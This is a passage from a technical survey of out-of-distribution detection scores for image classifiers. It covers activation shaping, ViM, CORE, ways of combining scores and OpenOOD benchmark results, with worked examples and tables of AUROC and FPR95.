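| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 45% | 39% | 37% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50% | 34% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 77% | 45% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 88% | 90% | 55% |

Ranked Activation Shift discards the overall strength of the features, yet it usually separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better. Much of the signal must therefore lie in the pattern of strong and weak features, which complicates the view of energy as a measure of how strongly the network responds.

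The method can still lower AUROC on CIFAR-10, where it fell by 3 points for house numbers and 2 points for handwritten digits, although it rose for textures and places. Guglielmo and Masana also tried only lowering the features above the profile, or only raising those below it. On ImageNet, each change alone raised average AUROC by about 2 points, and the full method raised it by 2.9. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from suppressing extreme features, which is how ReAct's explanation would account for it. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone gained 1.5 points, while the full method gained only 0.2.

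Most of the improvement came from reducing the spread of energies within the ID and OOD groups. On ImageNet, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, while the average energies barely changed. Accuracy with the edited features stayed within about 0.2 points of the original. On a ResNet-18, the method added 6% to the running time. The profile needs no labels, and a small number of ID images, including ones held out from training, was enough to improve on plain energy.

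The same replacement can be applied before computing a Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered average FPR95 to 50%, compared with 73% for Mahalanobis++. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it made almost no difference.

AdaSCALE, another 2026 method, keeps SCALE's ratio but adjusts the percentile for each image. It slightly perturbs the image and measures how much the highest features change, since they tend to change more in OOD images. This requires an extra backward pass through the network. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, while Ranked Activation Shift had 0.87. On CIFAR-10, they had 0.87 and 0.78, while Ranked Activation Shift had 0.90.

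### Statistics from before pooling

Two other 2026 methods use information from the step just before the feature vector is computed. In most convolutional networks, the last stage produces a small grid of numbers for each feature, and global average pooling reduces each grid to its average. The grids (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both become 1, although the first shows a strong response in one place and the second a weak response everywhere. Either the maximum (4 or 1) or the standard deviation (1.7 or 0) would distinguish them.

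*Catalyst* computes one statistic (the mean, standard deviation or maximum) for each grid, clips it at a level c as ReAct does, and multiplies −E(x) by the sum of the results. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, combining Catalyst with ReAct lowered average FPR95 over four far-OOD sets from 31% to 17%, compared with 22% for SCALE. The 17% result used the mean, which is the ordinary pooled feature, and the maximum gave 18%, so the ImageNet gain doesn't show that pooling discards useful information. There is better evidence that it does on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where adding Catalyst lowered ReAct's FPR95 from 30% to 20% with the mean and to 13% with the maximum. On near-OOD images, the gains over SCALE were marginal.

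DAVIS changes the features themselves. One version replaces each average with the grid's maximum. The other adds a multiple of the standard deviation:

new feature = mean + γ · standard deviation

The last layer or a k-NN search then uses the new features. The table reports the second version's FPR95, averaged over five far-OOD sets, for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Score | Ordinary features | With DAVIS |
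|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 25% | 23% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SCALE | 99% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt-B | k-NN | 67% | 39% |
| Swin-B | k-NN | 69% | 37% |

The improvement was small on the ResNet-50 but large on the newer networks. On Swin-B, a transformer that still pools its final grid, k-NN's FPR95 on near-OOD images fell from 83% to 59%.

Each method has a setting to tune, either the clipping level c or the multiple γ. In both papers, this setting was chosen by adding random noise to ID images and treating the results as OOD. For DAVIS, the best γ ranged from 0.5 for the older ImageNet networks to 3 for the CIFAR networks. Neither method applies directly to a standard ViT, which takes its features from a single "class token" instead of pooling a grid.

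### Networks with negative features

A ResNet's features can't be negative, because the network applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to its final grids before pooling them. Vision transformers and many recent convolutional networks have no ReLU at that point, so their features can have either sign. This severely degrades ASH's performance. The table gives AUROC from Kim and colleagues, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet.

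| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ASH-S | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| VRA | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| SCALE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Logit scaling | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SCALE with absolute values | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a penalty for mixed evidence | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

On the two transformers, ASH-S performs far below chance, so it usually rates OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Both 2026 papers on scaling attribute this to the ratio r = Q/Qₚ. With no negative features, Q includes everything in Qₚ, so r is at least 1. Negative features cancel positive ones in Q, so r can fall below 1. Suppose the features are (3, 2, −1, −3) and the upper half counts toward Qₚ. Then Q is 1, Qₚ is 5 and r is 0.2. If the last feature is −5 instead, Q is −1 and r is −0.2, so multiplying the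 features by exp(r), which is about 0.82, shrinks them.

Pruning appears to cause most of ASH's collapse on the ViT. The ratio can't be the main cause, because ASH-P, which doesn't use it, had an AUROC of 0.22 in Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ViT-B/16, about the same as ASH-S. SCALE, which uses the ratio but doesn't prune, had 0.69, close to plain energy's 0.72. Pruning turns (3, 2, −1, −3) into (3, 2, 0, 0), which discards −3, even though it is as strong a response as 3 and raises the logit of any class with a negative weight for that feature. VRA, which also cuts off low values, does badly on the ViT too, while ReAct, which cuts off only high ones, improves on energy.

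Hassan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for ASH-S on ConvNeXt-B, while Guglielmo and Masana report 0.27, as do Kim and colleagues. Their results for plain energy also differ, at 0.87, 0.59 and 0.58 respectively. The difference in plain energy suggests that Hassan and colleagues used different trained weights or read the features at a different point in the network, so their ASH-S result is probably not evidence that ASH works on ConvNeXt.

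Logit scaling avoids some of the damage, at least in Kim and colleagues' version, which sets negative features to zero when computing the ratio but leaves the logits intact. Their own method instead uses absolute values in both sums:

r = (sum of all |zᵢ|) / (sum of the largest |zᵢ|)

For (3, 2, −1, −3), this gives 9/6 = 1.5. For a network without negative features, it is the same as SCALE.

Kim and colleagues then subtract a penalty for mixed evidence, which they call anti-coherence. The logit of the predicted class is a sum of products, each a feature times its class weight. The penalty is proportional to the share of negative products, measured by absolute size. If the products are 3, 2 and −1, the share is 1/6. This share tends to be larger for OOD images. The penalty raised AUROC on all ten networks tested, although on the ViT it also raised FPR95 from 61% to 63%. The method has two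 settings to tune, the percentile and the strength of the penalty. It did worse than several older scores on CIFAR-100, and Kim and colleagues suspect the reason is the small number of images per class. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, it would be a serious limitation for small sensor data sets.

The plain Mahalanobis distance still had a higher AUROC than this method on all seven networks with negative features. On the three networks without them (two ResNets and a MobileNetV2), this method had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.52 to 0.72 for Mahalanobis. Whether the features pass through a ReLU is easy to check, and on ImageNet it is a better guide for choosing between the two scores than their averages over many networks.

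## Combining feature distances with class outputs

Activation shaping changes the features, but the score still comes from the logits alone. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, at most ten directions in feature space affect the logits. An image's features can move any distance along the remaining directions without changing its MSP or energy. Feature distances cover all 512 directions but don't use the class weights, so they can flag harmless variation. For example, a known vehicle on unfamiliar ground may lie far from the training features even if the network recognizes it easily. Combining the two scores should help if each detects out-of-distribution images that the other misses.

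### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both kinds of score have the same flaw, because neither measures whether an image comes from a different distribution. A feature distance measures how unusual the image's features are, and a logit score measures how uncertain the network's class prediction is. Training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn to tell the distributions apart.

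Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate, but it had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and the features of dog photographs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.54. Logit scores fail when an in-distribution image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and logit scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

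To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector couldn't do. Even with features from a very large transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, this "oracle" fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set for ImageNet. A curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't, so the oracle's score isn't a strict limit.

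A second problem is that the useful directions depend on the OOD images. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the directions for the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average across four networks. But on one transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images.

Even a perfect model of the ID data wouldn't solve this. Suppose that ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The exact ID density is lower at −3 than at 2, so a score based on it ranks −3 as more likely to be OOD, although 2 is the most typical OOD value and −3 almost never occurs among OOD images.

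The argument rules out a guarantee of detecting every kind of OOD image, but a score could still usefully detect many kinds. The three-class network is a deliberately unfavorable case, though a sensor classifier with few classes is more like it than like an ImageNet network.

### How ViM adds a class

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, turn the part of the features that lies outside the usual directions into the logit of one additional class:

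1. Shift the origin of the feature space to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where W holds the class weights, b holds the biases and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The logits are then plain products of weights and shifted features.
2. Put the shifted features of the training images in the rows of a matrix X, and find the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. They span the principal subspace.
3. For a new image, remove the part of its shifted features that lies in this subspace. The length of the rest is the residual, ρ(x).
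4. Multiply the residual by α, the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual.
5. Append αρ(x) to the logits and apply softmax. The probability of the added class is the OOD score.

As a formula,

ViM(x) = exp(αρ(x)) / (exp(αρ(x)) + Σᵢ exp(aᵢ))

This ranks images in the same order as αρ(x) + E(x), so ViM is the energy score plus a scaled residual.

Suppose a network has three features, no biases, and two classes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first two axes span the principal subspace, so the residual is the size of the third feature. If the training images have an average largest logit of 6 and an average residual of 1.5, α is 4.

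| Image | Features | Energy | Residual | Added logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 1) | −5.02 | 1 | 4 | 0.27 |
| B | (5, 1, 2) | −5.02 | 2 | 8 | 0.95 |
| C | (9, 1, 2) | −9.00 | 2 | 8 | 0.27 |

ViM separates B from both A and C because B has a large residual without a strong class response to offset it. Energy alone can't distinguish B from A, and the residual alone can't distinguish it from C. ViM scales the added logit to be about as large as the largest ordinary logit for a typical training image, so familiar images often score near 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning.

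Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 otherwise. This rule needs adjusting for small networks such as ResNet-18, which has 512 features, so D = 512 would leave no residual. They also suggest setting D to the number of classes, and found that performance changed little over a wide range of D. The number of training images must be well above D, or the subspace fits them almost perfectly and α becomes enormous. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 images and did not need their labels.

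The main test used BiT, a variant of ResNet, trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is a varied set of 17,632 photographs that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool detectors. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Residual alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
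| Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ViM | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

ViM beat both of its parts on every set. Two other scores had a higher AUROC than ViM on iNaturalist, probably because those images had the smallest residuals of the four sets. ViM's average was 4 points higher than the next best, but on five other networks it led by only 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### CORE and the direction of the residual

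ViM uses the length of the residual but not its direction. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use the direction instead, and define the residual separately for each class. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, they split the features z into

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class, and the second has no effect on it. Averaging z⊥ over the training images of a class gives that class's typical residual direction. For a new image, the residual term c(x) is the cosine of the angle between its z⊥ and the typical direction of the predicted class. With the sign chosen so that larger means less like the training data, the score is

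CORE(x) = (E(x) − mean of E) / (s.d. of E) − (c(x) − mean of c) / (s.d. of c)

The means and standard deviations come from ID training images. Suppose the predicted class has weights (1, 0, 0) and the typical residual direction is (0, 1, 0). The feature vectors (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2) have the same logit for this class and residuals of the same length, but the cosines between their residuals and the typical direction are 1 and 0, respectively.

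Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores, including ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a k-NN distance. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| k-NN | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
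| Mahalanobis++ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| ComboOOD | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| CORE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

CORE had the highest average, 0.849, but Mahalanobis++ was close behind at 0.836. CORE's main advantage is that it never did badly. It also beat each of its two terms used alone on all five networks.

The ImageNet columns show results with only about 13 stored or fitted images per class. With all the training images, k-NN's AUROC on the ViT rose from 0.45 to 0.78 and ComboOOD's from 0.71 to 0.84, while CORE's rose by less than a point. Sun and colleagues found almost no loss in performance when they stored 1% of ImageNet, but they also reduced k, so an unsuitable k may explain part of k-NN's low score here. CORE's stability makes sense because it estimates one direction per class instead of a full covariance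 matrix. However, the networks themselves had trained on all of ImageNet, as in Sun and colleagues' test.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two terms fail nearly independently because z∥ and z⊥ are perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent scores, and the energy also depends on z⊥ through the logits of the other classes. On ID images, the correlation between the terms was below 0.1 on three networks but 0.32 on the ResNet-50 and 0.49 on the WideResNet.

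### Testing several scores at once

CORE adds its two terms, so an unusually ID-like value of one can cancel an OOD-like value of the other. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two independent scores that follow standard Gaussians for ID images. If OOD images raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution for ID and OOD images. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the sum then detects only 10% of OOD images, while testing the scores separately detects 26%. If OOD images instead raise both scores by 1, the sum works better, detecting 55% compared with 47%.

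Separate tests need a common scale, which p-values provide. The p-value of a score is roughly the share of ID images that score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of calibration images scoring at least as high) / (1 + n)

The n calibration images are ID images held out from fitting. If 4 out of 99 score at least as high as the new image, p is 5/100 = 0.05. Magesh and colleagues sort the p-values of all K scores from smallest to largest and flag the image if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

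α · i / (K · (1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for an unrepresentative calibration set. With enough calibration images, the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set in use stays below α with high probability, not just on average over possible sets.

The guarantee requires many more calibration images as the number of scores grows. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.017 for two scores and 0.0015 for eleven. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of calibration images, a single score out of eleven needs at least 664 images to trigger a flag alone. By the paper's formula, a guarantee with 90% confidence takes about 360 images for two scores and more than 10,000 for eleven. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000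 for up to eleven scores, and the measured false-alarm rate still stayed below its limit.

One method combines energy with Mahalanobis distances and Gram scores from several layers. A Gram score measures how far the correlations between features fall outside their training range. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% false alarms, energy alone detected 42% to 97% of OOD images, depending on which of four OOD sets was used, and the combination detected 95% to 98%. A rule that flagged an image when at least half the scores flagged it detected 81% to 84%. But much of the gain may come from using more layers rather than from combining different kinds of score. On a ResNet-34 with ImageNet photographs as the OOD set, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance detected 85%, the distances from five layers together detected 97%, and adding the other scores didn't improve on that.

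*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists other ways to combine p-values, including Fisher's, Bonferroni's and Simes's methods. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) computes two p-values for each of several encoders, one from normalized and one from unnormalized features. It takes the smaller of the two, converts it back to a p-value using the distribution of these minimums on held-out ID images, and takes the smallest result across the encoders. The conversion matters because the smaller of two independent p-values falls below 0.05 for 9.75% of ID images, rather than 5%.

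### Voting, distribution functions and optimal transport

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, tested four rules on combinations of 28 scores:

- **Majority vote:** flag the image if at least half the scores exceed their thresholds, which all have the same false-alarm rate.
- **Empirical distribution function:** compute the share of calibration images that score no higher than the new image on *every* score, and flag the image if this share is large.
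- **Copula:** estimate the same share by fitting a smooth curve to each score and a function, the copula, that describes their dependence.
- **Optimal transport:** match the calibration images' sets of scores to points on nested spheres, with the smallest total squared distance. The combined score of a new image is the average radius matched to its five nearest calibration images.

Under the distribution-function rule, unlike in multiple testing, one very high score isn't enough to flag an image. An image that exceeds all calibration images on one score but only half of them on another gets a combined score of at most 0.5.

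Novello and colleagues combined up to four scores, building the sets step by step and keeping the three best at each step. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD.

| ID data and OOD type | Best single score | Vote | Empirical | Copula | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
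| CIFAR-100, far | 0.866 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.953 |

The choice of scores matters more than the rule for combining them. For sets of more than two scores, the best copula was the independence copula, which multiplies the individual shares. A different search over score sets raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by 4.5 points to 0.883, but gains on the CIFAR near-OOD sets were at most 2 points.

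These gains are optimistic estimates for anyone without OOD examples, because Novello and colleagues chose the scores using half of each OOD set and tested them on the other half. They also drew up shortlists using unrelated images in place of OOD examples, but still used images from the actual OOD sets to pick the final combination. They used a quarter of the ID test images to calibrate the rules and another quarter to choose the scores, which they concede may be too much where data are scarce.

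### Whether combining answers the critique

Li and colleagues tested the idea directly by adding normalized Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The sum improved detection on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat simpler methods either. With transformers on ImageNet-OOD, it performed about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

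CORE, a later method, also has mixed near-OOD results. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for energy alone. On SSB-hard, the most difficult OOD set for the ImageNet ResNet-50, CORE had an AUROC of 0.68 and energy had 0.70. With Swin-B, however, CORE had the highest AUROC on SSB-hard, 0.83 compared with 0.79 for energy.

Combining scores addresses only part of the critique. It helps when the features contain a difference that one score ignores, as with BiT and textures. But energy, the residual and the Mahalanobis distance are all computed from the same feature vector, so if a dog and a cat produce the same vector, they get the same value on every score and no merging rule can separate them. Scores from earlier layers or other encoders can add information. This may be why the multi-layer combination of Magesh and colleagues did so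 well, although they tested it mostly on far-OOD images.

Training on examples of unfamiliar images also adds information, but Li and colleagues found that it generalizes poorly to other kinds of unfamiliar images. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Outlier Exposure, one such method, also lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%.

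## How the scores rank on natural-image benchmarks

Researchers who propose a new score usually choose their own networks and OOD sets, so results are hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to compare nearly 40 methods using the same tests, data splits and tuning rules. No score is best on every benchmark; ASH, for example, leads on ImageNet-1K but does far worse than MSP on CIFAR-10.

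### The OpenOOD tests

OpenOOD has four standard benchmarks.

| ID data | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |
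| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |

Each near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a detector can't separate them by differences in collection or resizing. Zhang and colleagues removed about 2,500 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes, and left out two popular OOD sets because obvious artifacts make their images too easy to detect. The group results are unweighted averages over the sets, so NINCO, with 5,879 images, counts as much as SSB-hard, with 49,000.

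For the first three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times with ordinary cross-entropy loss. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50. For scores with a tunable setting, OpenOOD uses the value with the highest AUROC on a validation set of ID and OOD images. The OOD validation images share no classes with the test images.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K

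The table gives AUROC in percent, so chance is 50.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| k-NN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
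| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH moves from last place to first, and on near-OOD images k-NN drops from first to seventh. The order is only partly reversed, however. The plain Mahalanobis distance does badly on both benchmarks. On near-OOD images, the relative distance is second or third, and MSP and energy are fourth and fifth on both benchmarks. On far-OOD images, k-NN still beats energy on ImageNet-1K.

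Some of the gaps are too small to trust. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, MSP, energy and ReAct are within a point of one another, and their standard deviations over three runs range from 0.25 to 0.61. k-NN's lead over energy and ASH's deficit are much larger. The ImageNet-1K results have no error bars. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), two ResNet-50s trained separately on ImageNet had MSP AUROCs of 81.1 and 79.9 on textures, so ASH's near-OOD lead of 0.8 points over ReAct might disappear in a new training run.

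Even the order of MSP and the logit scores on CIFAR-10 is unsettled. Wang and colleagues' comparison of OOD detection and open-set recognition also used ResNet-18s and averaged over five runs. There, the maximum logit beat MSP by 1.0 point on six OOD sets and by 1.4 points on held-out classes from the same data. In OpenOOD, the maximum logit was 0.5 points behind MSP on near-OOD images and 0.4 points ahead on far-OOD images.

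### What could cause the reversal

ImageNet-1K has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and 24 times as many training images. Its images are also larger, its network has 2,048 features instead of 512, and its OOD sets are different. The two columns alone can't show which of these differences causes the reversal.

The other two benchmarks narrow it down. The table shows how far each score is above or below energy, in AUROC points.

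| ID data | k-NN, near | k-NN, far | ASH, near | ASH, far | Mahalanobis, near | Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.1 | +1.8 | −12.3 | −12.7 | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.7 | +2.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −22.2 | −10.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | −0.9 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +3.0 | −20.6 | −16.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | −4.8 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +6.3 | −20.5 | −15.2 |

Most of ASH's recovery and most of the Mahalanobis distance's decline happen between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These two benchmarks use the same network design, image size and number of training images, so the change doesn't require large photographs or a million training examples. The number of classes rises from 10 to 100, while the number of images per class falls from 5,000 to 500, and the comparison can't separate their effects. This matters for sensor data because a radar set with ten classes and 300 images of each has as many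 classes as CIFAR-10 but is closer to CIFAR-100 in images per class.

From ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, k-NN loses another 3.9 near-OOD points relative to energy. The OOD sets stay the same, but the number of classes and the network both change. The network is a plausible part of the explanation, because Guglielmo and Masana found that the strongest features behave differently in the ResNet-18s and the ResNet-50.

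### How little is gained on near-OOD images

The best of the other seven scores improves on MSP by the following amounts.

| ID data | Near-OOD gain | Far-OOD gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 (k-NN) | 2.8 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 (energy) | 5.2 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200 | none | 3.8 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | 2.2 (ASH) | 10.5 (ASH) |

These gains are slightly optimistic because the best score was chosen after seeing the test results. Even so, no score improves on MSP by as much as 3 points on near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, ASH orders about 70% fewer pairs wrongly than MSP for far-OOD images, but only 9% fewer for near-OOD images.

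For near-OOD images, avoiding a bad score matters more than finding the best one. On the near-OOD images of ImageNet-1K, replacing MSP with k-NN lowers performance by 4.9 points, and replacing it with the plain Mahalanobis distance lowers it by 20.6.

### The advantage of having a setting to tune

Tuning on OOD images helps only the scores with adjustable settings. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, follow the OpenOOD protocol and list the options for each score. There are seven percentiles for ASH, six for ReAct, and five values of k for k-NN, the smallest of which is 50. MSP, energy, ViM and both Mahalanobis distances have no options.

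The tuning images also resemble some of the test images. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, one of the three far-OOD test sets, and for CIFAR they come from Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. A user with no OOD images would have to guess the percentile, and a bad guess can make detection much worse, as it did in ReAct's original ImageNet experiment. OpenOOD's main results don't include the adjustable scores at untuned settings, so readers can't tell from them how much of ASH's lead depends on tuning.

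On CIFAR-10, ReAct stays within a point of energy while ASH falls 12 points behind, possibly because of the options available for tuning. ReAct can be tuned to the 99th percentile, where it clips almost nothing and is close to plain energy. ASH's lowest option is the 65th percentile, which still sets about two thirds of the features to zero, so tuning can't select a setting that leaves the features nearly unchanged.

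### The same network trained in 56 ways

Changing how the classifier is trained can matter as much as changing the score. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-1K classifier with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose from 78.2 to 82.2. That gain was bigger than the one from replacing MSP with ASH on a network trained without AugMix. But on ImageNet-200, the augmentation method RegMixup lowered ASH's AUROC from 82.4 to 79.4 while raising MSP's from 83.3 to 84.1.

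Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included data augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive and self-supervised learning, and newer ones designed for high accuracy. They tested the scores on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, as well as on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images. They retuned the adjustable scores for every network, so settings chosen for the original network do not explain the results.

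The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the pairing of score and recipe for 21%, the recipe alone for 10%, and the score alone for only 7%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most scores perform poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third. A score's average performance is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work on a particular network.

ReAct is a good score, but its performance can drop sharply. The table gives FPR95 for ImageNet classifiers, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 combines both with other regularization.

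| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

Accuracy improves with each newer training recipe, but out-of-distribution detection gets worse. With the TorchVision 2 recipe, ReAct does worse than the maximum logit. The newer recipes shrink the features and push many of them toward zero, which removes the difference in activations that ReAct relies on. Scores based on distances or on correlations between features are more stable across recipes.

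Higher accuracy doesn't always harm detection. Averaged over all the scores, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original network, then declined slightly. The correlation above that level was only −0.08, and the AugMix network was more accurate than the original and among the best for detection. Wang and colleagues had found that accuracy and detection improve together on small benchmarks but not on large ones. Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that either pattern can appear, depending on the range of accuracies and training recipes in a study.

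Activation shaping still did well on average. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.2 out of 21, although its rank varied greatly between networks. Only ten of the 56 networks used the newer high-accuracy recipes, so the average is weaker evidence of how the scores perform on those networks. The Gram score, which uses feature correlations from several layers, had a mean rank of 6.5 and was more consistent. It is one of the worst scores in OpenOOD's own results, with near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 61.7 and 79.7 on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method more closely, so a score's low rank in a benchmark may sometimes be due to the implementation rather than the method.

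### Mistakes by the classifier

The same study shows that MSP tends to be low when the classifier is wrong, so it does not reliably separate misclassified ID images from OOD ones. This matters for less accurate classifiers, which misclassify more ID images.

| Score | AUROC, correctly classified ID images | AUROC, misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| k-NN | 89.1 | 84.0 |
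| Gram | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. If the column values held for other classifiers, MSP would have an AUROC of 89.6 at 95% accuracy, compared with 88.9 for k-NN. At 70% accuracy, MSP would fall to 83.8 and k-NN to 87.6. The two would be equal at about 91% accuracy. That point will differ for other data, but k-NN's advantage over MSP should grow as a classifier makes more mistakes.

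Whether this counts against MSP depends on what the detector is for. An operator who wants to reject every unreliable answer may also want misclassified images flagged, but someone looking for new vehicle types would consider those flags false alarms.

### Newer comparisons on small networks

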